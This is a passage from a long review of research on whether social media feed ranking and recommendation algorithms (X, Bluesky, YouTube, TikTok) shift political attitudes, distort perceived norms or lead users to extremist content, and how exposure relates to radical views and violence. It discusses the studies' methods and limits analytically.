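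The data support several steps of this explanation. Among people who shared their X account names, those who switched the ranking on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account, and the increase in activists they followed was entirely on the conservative side. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological. People who switched the ranking off did not change whom they followed.

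The table also shows that, after seven weeks, the people who had switched the ranking on gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. This would happen if ranking moved people to a new position fairly quickly and left them there. But the long-term users had never chosen the chronological feed, and the two groups differed in age, education and race, so the match could be a coincidence.

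The accounts people followed may not fully explain the change in attitudes. The rise in people following any conservative account was smaller than the rise in unfavourable views of Zelensky, and seven weeks of direct exposure to the ranked feed probably also influenced them. The researchers never switched the ranking on and then off for the same person. They inferred that the effect lasts by comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds. Adjusting for measured differences between the groups did not change the results, but people who actively choose a chronological feed may care more about controlling what they see, and may react differently when they lose that control.

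This explanation also fits the results from Facebook. Nearly all its users had had a ranked feed for years by 2020, so Guess and colleagues could only test what happens when ranking stops. If Facebook works as X does, they would have found no effect on attitudes even if ranking had changed people's views long before. The explanation also fits studies in which people leave a platform altogether, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving Facebook before the 2020 election lowered support for Trump, but not by enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

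The same process may not explain Facebook's results. In 2020, a Facebook feed drew heavily on friends, whom people mostly knew from elsewhere, so ranking had less influence over the pool of posts than it did on X. Facebook did recommend pages and groups, but nobody has shown that they changed people's opinions. To find out, researchers would have needed a large group of Facebook users who had never used the ranked feed.

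The studies also measured different outcomes, which explains much of the apparent conflict between them without any theory about followed accounts. The clearest changes on X were in views of current issues, such as the war in Ukraine, and they went in one political direction. The Facebook studies concentrated on polarisation and knowledge. Research on both platforms measured affective polarisation and found no detectable effect, and on X this was true even when the ranking was switched on.

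The X experiment therefore refutes the common argument that ranking must be harmless because removing it changes nothing. It does not establish that Facebook's ranking had changed its users' politics, or that affective polarisation can't change. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports on a trial with 1,256 X users in which deliberately re-ranking hostile posts did change affective polarisation.

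### How a few accounts come to look typical

Ranking can also affect what people believe about each other without changing their own opinions. The people who post most are unusual, so the posts a user sees don't represent the people they follow. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts. Five belong to angry partisans who each post 20 hostile messages a day, and the other 95 people each post one friendly message a day. A chronological feed of everything they wrote would be 51% hostile, although only 5% of the people were. If a ranking system made each hostile post twice as likely to appear as a friendly one, the figure would rise to 68%.

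A user who judged their network by its posts would conclude that most people in it were hostile. In this example, the chronological feed causes most of the error because it over-represents people who post often, and ranking adds to it. An experiment that compares a ranked feed with a chronological one measures only the error that ranking adds.

Someone could count people correctly and still misread how angry they are. William Brady, who studies moral emotions online, surveyed Twitter users about how outraged they had been when they posted particular messages, then asked other people to judge the same messages. The observers inferred more outrage than the posters reported.

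*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested feed ranking on a simulated social network in four studies with 7,295 people. Ranking by engagement filled the feed with political posts that were moral, emotional and loyal to the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, which made them more inclined to post similar things themselves. A ranking method designed to bridge political divides reduced these posts but led people to underestimate how common some of them were.

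The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes another controlled experiment, in which simple changes to how posts were sampled and ranked changed what about 1,500 participants came to believe. But people in laboratory studies have little other information to rely on, whereas real users know many of the people they follow.

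### Misperceived norms on Bluesky

Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, tested the idea on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so the researchers controlled the ranking and knew that nobody would change it without telling them. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and assigned each person to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users. Participants answered weekly surveys about their own views and what they thought others in their network believed.

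Before the election, the engagement feed showed people about 37% more posts expressing moral outrage than the chronological feed did, and after the election it showed nearly 80% more, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). It also showed 13% to 17% more toxic posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that only 6% of all posts on Bluesky were toxic, so this increase started from a low level.

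After the election, people with the engagement feed perceived more dislike of the other party in their network than people with the chronological feed did, by about 4.5 points on the survey's scale. They also perceived more dislike of their network's own party, by about 3.5 points. This fits the prediction that a few hostile accounts can come to look typical.

The engagement feed also made people about five points less accurate in judging how acceptable their network found toxic posts. But the error went in the opposite direction from the one the researchers had expected. Users thought that their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it really was. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often appear in the middle of a quarrel, so readers see the objections as well as the insults and conclude that people disapprove. (The university's press release quotes Brady in words that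 imply the reverse, but the summary of the paper's results agrees with Kellogg Insight.)

Ranking can therefore make hostility seem common without making it seem acceptable. People who think everyone approves of insults have a reason to join in, but people who see hostility as common and think others disapprove of it might say nothing. If moderate people stay quiet, angry accounts make up an even larger share of posts, though the Bluesky experiment did not establish this last step.

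Participants did not engage significantly more with toxic posts or with moral and emotional ones, though the analysis could rule out only large effects on behaviour. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. Their opinions on issues did not become detectably more or less extreme.

This seems to conflict with the simulated studies, in which people intended to post more after misjudging the norm. But an intention reported in a survey is easier to change than a habit, and most real users rarely post about politics. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the results may partly reflect how one side reacted to losing the election. The experiment does support the conclusion that two months of engagement ranking had a clearer effect on how people saw others than on the people themselves.

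### Do people notice?

Critics often add that users don't notice this influence. Costa writes in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, a Bocconi University article about the X experiment, that participants changed their views "without necessarily realizing why". This is plausible, but it is a guess. Gauthier and colleagues don't report asking participants whether they had noticed a tilt in their feeds or a change in their opinions, and none of the large experiments seems to have tested this directly.

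A study of X users gives limited, indirect evidence on whether knowing that a feed is ranked protects people from its influence. Participants knew which feed they were using and that the study was about the feed, though not what the researchers expected to find. The ranked feed still changed their views, so knowing only that a feed is ranked does not prevent the effect. Participants may not have known which way the feed leaned, and a warning about that might have protected them better.

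The Bluesky results suggest that people do not fully correct for ranking. Users who realised how much the feed overrepresented angry accounts could adjust their estimate of how hostile everyone else was. On average, participants adjusted too little or not at all. They may still have noticed the feed's influence, just as shoppers can know that supermarkets put sweets by the till to tempt them and still buy the sweets.

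Someone who follows an activist on X chooses to do so and can see the activist's posts, but can't easily tell which other accounts the ranking might have shown them or how many news reports it left out. Eli Pariser noticed that conservatives had disappeared from his Facebook feed only because he had chosen those friends himself and knew whom to expect. Users whose feeds are made up of strangers' posts don't know whom to expect, so they can't check who is missing.

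It is even harder for people to notice a change in their own opinions. In the X experiment, about 20 in every 100 people who stayed on the chronological feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with about 25 in every 100 who switched the ranking on. If the feed moved people only in that direction, about 20 of those 25 would have held the view anyway. All 25 could give sincere and perhaps good reasons for their opinion, but none of them could know what they would have thought after seven weeks with the other feed, so nobody can identify the five whose opinion depended on the ranking.

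Researchers could still test awareness across a group. They could ask participants which way their feed leaned and whether their views had moved, then compare the answers with the measured differences between the feeds. They could also tell a random half of the participants in advance which kinds of posts the ranking favours. If the warning shrank the effect, the feed influenced people partly because they did not know how it was tilted. If the warning made no difference, publishing a platform's ranking code would do little to protect its users, and the moral objection to such influence could not rest only on the fact that it is hidden.

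## Whether recommendations lead users to extremist content

Zeynep Tufekci argued in 2018 that recommendations lead people to increasingly extreme content. To test this properly, researchers would need to know what the platform recommended, what people watched, and what they would have watched without the recommendations. Nobody can observe the third, and many studies also lack data on one of the first two. Most of the research concerns YouTube and the American far right.

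### Comment trails and anonymous recommendations

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) used comments as evidence of what people had watched. They collected more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels, which they sorted into four groups. "Alt-right" channels promoted white supremacist ideas, such as a whites-only state. "Alt-lite" channels showed some sympathy for those ideas but denied holding them. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose set of academics and podcast hosts, including Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discussed controversial subjects such as race and IQ. Large media channels served as a comparison.

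The researchers then followed people who had commented only on the two milder groups in 2017. Of those they could still trace in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, commented on an Alt-right video that year. The figure for people who had commented only on media channels was roughly 5%. About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had previously commented only on the milder channels. This share could be much higher than 12% because the Alt-right audience was small, so a minority of the milder channels' large audience could make up much of it.

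Comments don't show how someone reached a video, and they come from a small and unusual part of the audience. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) pointed out in *Algorithmic Extremism* that Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views but only ten thousand comments, and that people sometimes comment to provoke or object. Objectors were probably rare on these channels, though. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked 900 comments by hand, only five criticised the video.

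Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined YouTube's role by collecting more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulating users who clicked through five of them at random. Simulated users who started from an Alt-lite channel came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts when they followed recommended channels, and about once in 2,000 when they followed recommended videos. The simulation ignored more than three-quarters of the video recommendations because they led to videos outside the sample, and none of the recommendations were personalised. The study is good evidence that part of the audience moved towards the Alt-right, but weak evidence that recommendations caused this.

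Ledwich and Zaitsev reached the opposite conclusion. They labelled 816 political YouTube channels and estimated that recommendations between the different kinds flowed mostly from fringe channels to mainstream ones. For example, an estimated 5.5 million more recommendations led from conspiracy channels to partisan right-wing channels, a group dominated by Fox News, than in the other direction. Conspiracy and white-identity channels received almost no recommendations from other groups. Of four common claims about radicalisation on YouTube, the researchers found partial support only for the claim that recommendations keep people within similar content. This was much truer of mainstream channels than of extreme ones.

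Ledwich and Zaitsev had collected these recommendations with an anonymous account that had no viewing history. McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, objected that the results therefore applied only to new viewers, since recommenders are meant to adapt to the individual. Ledwich and Zaitsev had doubted that personalisation would make a drastic difference, but their follow-up with Laukemper, *Radical bubbles on YouTube* (2022), supported McCann. The study gave automated viewers different political viewing histories. All except the one that watched mainstream media received fewer mainstream videos than an anonymous viewer did. The resulting filter bubbles were only moderate, however, and they were weak for viewers of conspiracy channels and of channels about QAnon, a far-right conspiracy theory.

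### What people watched

Browsing records include people who watch videos but never comment. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans, on YouTube and elsewhere, from January 2016 to December 2019. They estimated that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos at least once in an average month. People whose political viewing was mainly far-right made up about 0.05% of users, and this group shrank slightly after 2016. But the far right's share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, so its audience was watching more even though it hadn't grown.

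The researchers looked at the page each person had visited just before a video. The table gives the results for far-right channels and three other groups. "Anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive ideas about race and identity, include much of the Intellectual Dark Web.

| Previous page | Far right | Anti-woke | Mainstream left | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 38.6% | 40.1% | 32.0% |
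| YouTube homepage | 7.9% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Another website | 41.3% | 35.5% | 33.7% | 40.2% |
| Search | 6.4% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| YouTube channel page or other | 8.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 4.7% |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues emphasise that people were nearly twice as likely to reach a far-right video from somewhere other than a previous video. This understates the possible role of recommendations, because the other sources include YouTube's homepage, which consists largely of recommendations. About 44% of far-right video views came from either a previous video or the homepage, compared with 51% for the mainstream left and 41% for the centre. Recommendations may therefore have brought far-right channels many of their views, but they did not favour those channels. These figures are rough, because someone can go from one video to another without clicking on a recommendation, and the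 researchers could misread the route when a person had several browser tabs open.

If recommendations led people towards the far right during a visit, far-right videos should be more common late in long sessions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that in sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. Four-fifths of all sessions contained only one video, so a typical visit was too short for recommendations to lead someone gradually to extremist content.

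Users could still move toward extremist content over months. From one month to the next, about 2% of the anti-woke group moved into the far-right group, while 6% of the far-right group moved the other way. These rates weaken the idea that anti-woke channels mainly lead viewers to the far right. They do not show which flow involved more people, because the anti-woke group became much larger than the far-right one.

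Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that far-right viewers on YouTube were also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites. This suggests that many already had a taste for far-right content before finding it on YouTube, although browsing records can't rule out that some acquired it on YouTube and then looked for more elsewhere. The records also didn't include recommendations that people ignored.

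Chen and colleagues recorded both what YouTube recommended and what people watched. Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization* (2023) reports that only 6% of the 1,181 participants watched extremist videos, and most of those people subscribed to extremist channels. That is about 70 people, a small sample for detailed claims about extremist viewers. These viewers tended to have already expressed high levels of resentment about race and gender. Many reached the videos through their subscriptions or links on other websites, and YouTube rarely recommended extremist videos to people who did not subscribe to such channels.

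Chen and colleagues found that resentful people who watched alternative or extremist channels also received YouTube recommendations for more such videos. A later audit quotes this result in support of its own findings. The recommender therefore helped to maintain a dedicated audience, even if it seldom drew in new viewers.

The finding about subscriptions leaves open whether earlier recommendations led people to subscribe. A YouTube recommendation in 2017 could have led to a subscription that looked like a free choice when researchers recorded it in 2020, just as X's ranked feed led some people to follow activists. The viewers' resentment came before the viewing that Chen and colleagues measured, but it may have come after other videos they had watched on YouTube.

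### Bots that follow every recommendation

Researchers can use automated accounts to isolate what YouTube offers a given kind of viewer, because the accounts don't have preferences that affect the results. In the largest of these audits, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 such accounts, known as sock puppets. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded each account's homepage and let YouTube choose the next video 20 times in a row.

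The homepages mostly matched the bots' training. The top recommendation was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing bots, and very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing ones. The recommended videos barely became more extreme as the bots moved along the trail. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average slant of the very right-wing videos shown to very right-wing bots rose from 0.77 to 0.79. For very left-wing videos shown to very left-wing bots, it moved from −0.75 to −0.79. However, very right-wing bots saw 37% more very right-wing videos at the end of the trail than at the start.

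Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 channels that they call problematic. The share of recommendations from these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Over the whole trail, 36.1% of the bots came across at least one such channel, including 32% of the centrist bots. These percentages are much higher than the share of recommendations because each bot received many recommendations, any of which could be from a listed channel.

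The channels listed as "problematic" include white supremacist and QAnon channels as well as socialist, religious conservative and Intellectual Dark Web ones. Ledwich and Zaitsev, who compiled one of the lists, gave the popular conservative commentator Ben Shapiro as an example of a religious conservative channel. The 36.1% is therefore not the share of bots that encountered extremists, which the audit does not establish. However, the lists cover fewer of the channels that appeared late in the trail, so the audit probably missed some extreme channels there.

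Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their bots followed every recommendation, which no real person would do. Iyer, in *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm*, also reports the criticism that the bots lacked real users' viewing histories. An audit discussed in Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* addressed that problem by having real people use YouTube and follow set rules for clicking on recommendations. It found a mild echo chamber and a slight pull to the right, but no rabbit hole for the vast majority of participants.

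### Counterfactual bots

A bot that follows recommendations to partisan videos leaves open whether the recommendations made any difference. The person it imitates might have found equally partisan videos, or worse ones, without help. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed a comparison to address this. It works as follows:

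1. The researchers take a sequence of 120 videos that a real person watched.
2. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watch the first 60 videos in the same order. YouTube then has the same information about all four.
3. One bot, the control, goes on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
4. The other three stop copying the person. One always takes the top recommendation beside the current video, another picks at random from that sidebar, and the last picks at random from the homepage.
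5. The researchers compare how partisan the two sets of videos are.

The comparison is a subtraction:

gap = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

The researchers scored each video by its channel, on a scale where 0 is the average and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. If a person's next 60 videos average 0.20 and those watched by the bot that took the top recommendation average 0.12, the gap is 0.08. The person would then have seen less partisan videos by always following YouTube's top recommendation. A negative gap would mean that the recommendations were more partisan than the person's choices.

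Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran the comparison for 125 viewing histories from 2021 and 2022. They included 93 from people who mostly watched far-right news, because an ordinary sample would contain too few such people to be useful. The gap was small for centrist viewers. For far-right viewers, it was positive and grew with the amount of far-right material they watched. A separate test on far-left viewers gave similar results.

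This method also helped explain a pattern in the earlier browsing records. People who watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more of them, but the records did not show whether YouTube's recommendations had changed in response or the viewers had become more interested. After such bursts, the real viewers chose videos that were further to the right of the recommendations than usual. This suggests that the viewers' interests had changed, at least over the next few dozen videos.

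In another test, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still offered a few far-right videos after 90. It adjusted even more slowly when the bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching. Someone who loses interest in the far right can therefore clear most of it from their recommendations by watching other things.

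Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap the user's "preference", but that label is too strong. YouTube was already recommending videos to the real person, so the path that the control bot copied reflects past recommendations as well as the person's own wishes. The gap compares a person who uses recommendations selectively with a bot that accepts all of them, not YouTube with and without a recommender. If years of recommendations had made someone more partisan, that change would already be present in the first 60 videos and would count as the person's preference.

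The method also covers only desktop viewing, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Within those limits, the study is the best available evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations, when followed automatically, lead far-right viewers to more extreme content than they would choose themselves.

### What viewers do with recommendations

Studies that use bots can't measure how people respond to changed recommendations, so one research team built a video site that looked like YouTube and offered real YouTube videos. The researchers altered YouTube's actual recommendations so that some participants saw a balanced selection and others a slanted one, then measured what people watched and what they thought about policy. The experiments involved more than 125,000 altered recommendations, and even heavily slanted ones had little short-term effect on people's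 policy opinions.

Because the researchers controlled the recommendations and real people chose among them, this design avoids the main weaknesses of browsing records and bot audits. But a short visit to an unfamiliar site does not closely resemble years of using YouTube, and a few people could be strongly affected without it showing in the average.

In studies, bots that accept every recommendation sometimes drift towards fringe content, while most people who watch such content appear to reach it in other ways. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) argues that these findings seem to conflict because recommenders do suggest niche videos, but most people don't want them and choose something else.

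Viewers' preferences can greatly affect how often they choose extreme videos. In an invented example, YouTube offers 20 videos, four of which are extreme. A bot that picks at random chooses an extreme video 20% of the time. Viewers choose in proportion to appeal, and the typical viewer finds each extreme video only a tenth as appealing as each of the others. That viewer chooses an extreme video about 2% of the time (0.4/16.4). A rare viewer who finds the extreme videos ten times as appealing as the rest chooses one 71% of the time (40/56).

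Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 600 users and 600 items, with the items divided among five topics from far left to far right. The system recommended items that similar users had already chosen. When simulated users picked at random, they saw more and more of the far-left and far-right items, which appealed to the fewest people. For users who began with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users followed their preferences, on average they chose extreme items no more often than they would have from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

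The researchers liken the model to an existence proof. It shows that both sets of findings can be true at once, but not that YouTube works this way. The model is not specific to extremism, and they expect the same pattern for a harmless niche such as Japanese carpentry. It also assumes users' tastes are fixed, which excludes the possibility that seeing extreme videos makes people want more of them.

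The counterfactual bots complicate the paradox, because they also accepted recommendations blindly but watched milder videos than the people they had copied. The results differ because Haroon and colleagues compared later recommendations with earlier ones, whereas the counterfactual method compares recommendations with a particular person's choices. A centrist's recommendations can include slightly more fringe channels over time, while a committed far-right viewer's recommendations remain milder than what that viewer seeks out.

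Recommendations could also encourage extreme videos by rewarding the people who make them. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) treats extremism as the joint result of what people watch and what creators produce in response to a platform's incentives. A bot audit can't detect this effect, because it tests how YouTube distributes existing videos. If recommendations helped a channel earn enough to keep publishing, they would have contributed even to views that came from subscribers and outside links.

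### Other years and other platforms

YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. According to Hosseinmardi and colleagues' paper on counterfactual bots, the company claimed that this cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) also found that YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos overall, though it warned that people with a history of watching them could still get more.

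Most of the reassuring evidence about YouTube dates from after these changes, including Chen and colleagues' records, Haroon and colleagues' audit and the counterfactual bots. Tufekci could therefore have been right about YouTube in 2018 even if her description no longer fits. Nobody outside the company can rerun the old system to check. The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 are the best evidence from the earlier period. They count against a general drift to the far right, but they don't show what YouTube recommended.

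Results for one platform are also a poor guide to another. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* tested YouTube, Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right, using accounts that engaged with far-right material. Only YouTube promoted extreme content in response. The amount of extremist content on a platform doesn't determine whether its recommender increases people's exposure to it.

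Newer audits use AI agents instead of bots that accept everything. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o operate 1,120 accounts on X for just over three weeks from election day in November 2024. The model played 14 invented people, whose ages, home towns and political views were based on census and survey data. For every post, it decided whether the person it was playing would like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on. Each account spent half its sessions in the ranked For You feed and half in the chronological one.

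Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed, and ranking amplified them by 39%, which implies they made up about 5.4% of the For You feed. Left-leaning accounts saw 80% more toxic posts in the ranked feed, while right-leaning accounts saw no significant increase. Ranking also produced a 32% increase in posts that set social or political groups against each other and a 23% increase in right-leaning posts, with no significant change for left-leaning posts.

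These results are consistent with earlier audits in which Twitter's ranking favoured angry and hostile posts. They are weaker evidence about extremism, which Morosini and colleagues did not measure. A post can be toxic without being extremist, and a polite argument for a white ethnostate might not count as toxic. The agents also had brand-new accounts, and the model's simulation of a "Faith and Flag Conservative" may not match what such people actually like. Simulating users with an AI agent is more plausible than assuming they accept every recommendation, but it still relies on an assumption about how people behave.

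Evidence on TikTok is more divided. Pecher and colleagues describe two audits that found a tilt to the right. One concluded that TikTok moved users towards far-right content even when they had not looked for it. The other, from the 2024 US election, found that TikTok pushed even accounts that had started with left-leaning videos towards right-leaning ones, mainly because of videos attacking the other party. Pecher and colleagues' own AI-driven accounts mostly drifted towards cooking unless they were interested in US politics, and their politically balanced accounts saw mostly left-leaning videos in January 2026. The news at the time, the age of the accounts and changes to TikTok's system could all contribute to the difference from the earlier audits. In an audit of Twitter during the 2024 election, new accounts got more right-leaning content, while established ones got more of whatever matched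 their politics.

The Insider reports that in one study in Germany, 78% of TikTok's political recommendations featured content linked to the AfD, a far-right party. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the political content on TikTok was about the AfD. If the party and its supporters posted far more than their rivals, even a chronological or random selection would contain a lot of AfD content.

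Recommendations may work differently again for YouTube's short videos, called Shorts. Pecher and colleagues cite a large audit of Shorts that started from videos about Taiwan's presidential election and the South China Sea dispute. The recommendations quickly moved to entertainment and other non-political subjects.

Short-video feeds also weaken the protection that the amplification paradox describes. On YouTube's ordinary pages, viewers who don't want an extreme video can see its title and thumbnail and choose not to click. In a feed like TikTok's, the video starts playing before they can choose, so everyone sees at least the opening seconds of whatever the system selects. Viewers can still swipe away, and the system can learn from that. But a bot that accepts every recommendation simulates what people see in these feeds more realistically than it does on the pages where most YouTube audits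 took place.

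## From seeing extremist content to holding extremist views or using violence

Most people who see extremist content do not adopt extremist views, and very few of those who do become violent. Radicalisation researchers therefore ask what else has to be present. *Understanding the Content, Context, and Impact of Far‐Right Extremist Propaganda Disseminated Online*, the plan for a systematic review, divides the other influences into three kinds. Push factors, such as poverty, injustice and state repression, give people a grievance. Pull factors, such as an extremist group's ideology or the chance to belong, make the group attractive. Personal factors are psychological. All three affect whether someone pays attention to propaganda and whether it persuades them.

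Contact with other people matters too. Schumann, Clemmow and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,500 people in Britain for *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information*. About 28% had at some point talked in person with someone who supported violence for political, religious or social goals, while 7.6% had chatted online with such a person. The question was broad, and a single conversation counted, but people clearly meet these ideas offline too. An attacker also needs the opportunity to act, including a weapon and a target.

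Age, income and similar characteristics are little help in predicting who will radicalise. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2019), in *A Field-Wide Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Putative Risk and Protective Factors*, found that sociodemographic factors had exceptionally small effects. *Far-Right Online Radicalization*, a literature review, concludes that people radicalise in several ways and that no simple causal model fits them all.

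*Radicalization and the internet*, a review of 382 publications from 2000 to 2025, describes the internet as a catalyst rather than a root cause of radicalisation. It reports that short-term exposure rarely radicalises anyone by itself, and that the effect depends on factors such as existing attitudes, aggression and a need to feel significant. A catalyst can still be a cause, however, because if a man with a grievance would not have carried out an attack without months of recommended propaganda, both the grievance and the recommendations contributed to it.

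According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, there is little evidence that algorithms radicalise people. That is a fair description of the research, but only 34 of those 382 publications followed people over time, so there would be little evidence of a slow effect even if one existed.

### Opinion and action

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe radicalisation of opinion and radicalisation of action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at its base, then sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top a few who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid has people who do nothing at its base, then legal activists, then people who break the law, and terrorists at the top.

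Not everyone passes through the levels in order. Some people hold extreme opinions for decades without acting on them. Others join a violent group out of love for a friend or a wish for excitement, and adopt its ideology later. A recommender might therefore increase the number of people who justify violence without increasing the number of attackers. It might also help someone who already holds extremist views to carry out an attack, for instance by showing them how earlier attackers did it, without changing their views.

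*Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* provides some evidence for separating extremist views from extremist action. It compared people who expressed extremist beliefs online and later took part in extremist action offline with people who expressed such beliefs but never acted. Expressing ideological views did not distinguish the two groups. Those who later acted talked more about violent action and how to carry it out, and wrote with more emotional intensity. Counting extremist opinions is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people will act on them. Beliefs may still matter, since everyone in the comparison had expressed extremist ones.

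### Surveys and experiments on exposure

*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) is the fullest synthesis. It combines 49 observational studies and four sets of experiments, mostly from Europe and North America. It measures opinion as support for ideological violence or willingness to use it, and action as involvement in it. The table gives the average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

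| Online activity | Correlation with radical opinion (95% interval) | Correlation with radical action (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Coming across radical content | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) |
| Seeking out or engaging with radical content | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.29) | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) |
| Time spent online | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.06) | – |
| Using Twitter | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.15) | – |
| Using Facebook | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11) | – |

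Heavy social media use has almost no relationship with radical opinions, while exposure to radical content has a modest one (a correlation of 0.24). Differences in exposure account for about 6% of the variation in opinions, though this is only a statistical association. Wolfowicz and colleagues note that other known risk factors for radical opinions tend to be stronger. Exposure ranks relatively high among risk factors for radical action.

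They also rate most of the evidence as low quality. Nearly all the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't establish whether the exposure or the opinion came first. The correlations don't account for other differences between people, such as age or self-control. Most studies relied on people's own reports of what they had seen, and people with a strong interest in a subject may remember more of it.

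Experiments can show whether the content or the views came first, but there are few of them, and they have tested very small doses. Across 12 samples with 3,196 people, a single exposure to potentially radicalising material raised support for violence by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.19, so there may have been no effect. The estimate was slightly higher, at 0.13, among people with aggressive personalities. Most participants read political messages or news stories, or watched clips from action films and protests, which are very different from real propaganda. Only one study used an explicitly extremist video, a six-minute Islamic State film. These results give reason to doubt that one video radicalises an ordinary viewer, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a feed that supplies such videos for a year.

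A later review, *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, also found an association of 0.47 standard deviations between exposure and violent behaviour. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23, the same as Wolfowicz and colleagues' figure for coming across radical content. The review's estimate comes from only two studies, both correlational.

### Coming across content and looking for it

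The difference between coming across extremist content and looking for it matters because a recommender mainly affects the first. Wolfowicz and colleagues' averages differ little between the two, but some individual surveys found a wide gap. Schumann and colleagues cite research on Belgian teenagers and young adults in which about half had come across radicalising material online and fewer than 4% had ever looked for it. Those who came across it more often were about twice as likely to report political violence. Those who looked for it more often were four times as likely to report violence against people and six times as likely to report it against property.

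Schumann and colleagues surveyed people in September 2021 and divided them into six groups by how likely they were to have come across extremist content and to have looked for it. The largest group had hardly done either. People in groups that were even moderately likely to have looked for it supported violence more than people who had probably come across it, even often, but were unlikely to have looked for it. Those most likely to have done both supported violence most.

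The obvious explanation, which Schumann and colleagues favour, is that people who look for extremist material already agree with it. If that is the full explanation, recommendations matter much less than critics fear. But exposure can also lead people to look for more. According to one theory of incidental news exposure, people quickly judge whether something they stumble on is relevant to them. They ignore most of it, but if something seems relevant, they think it over and may start looking for more. A young man who sees a recommended video in January and searches for the speaker in February will count as a seeker in a March survey. Anyone comparing seekers with people who only came across the material will then mistake part of the video's effect for his prior inclination.

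Active searching can also lead to passive exposure. A person who searches for extremist videos will probably be recommended more of them afterwards, and may report coming across these by accident. So some of the association between passive exposure and extremism could exist because extremists' own searches shape what they are recommended. To separate this from an effect of the recommendations themselves, researchers would have to vary the recommendations at random and record who began searching.

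### Christchurch

Investigators can trace one person's history in much more detail than a survey can. On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. In 2020 the Royal Commission on the attack reported that the gunman claimed he did not often comment on extreme right-wing sites and that YouTube was a far more important source of information and inspiration for him. The commissioners knew he had visited message boards such as 4chan but thought the evidence fitted his account. According to International Business Times' *How YouTube Content Played A Role In Mass Shooting*, their report also found that he used YouTube videos to modify his weapons.

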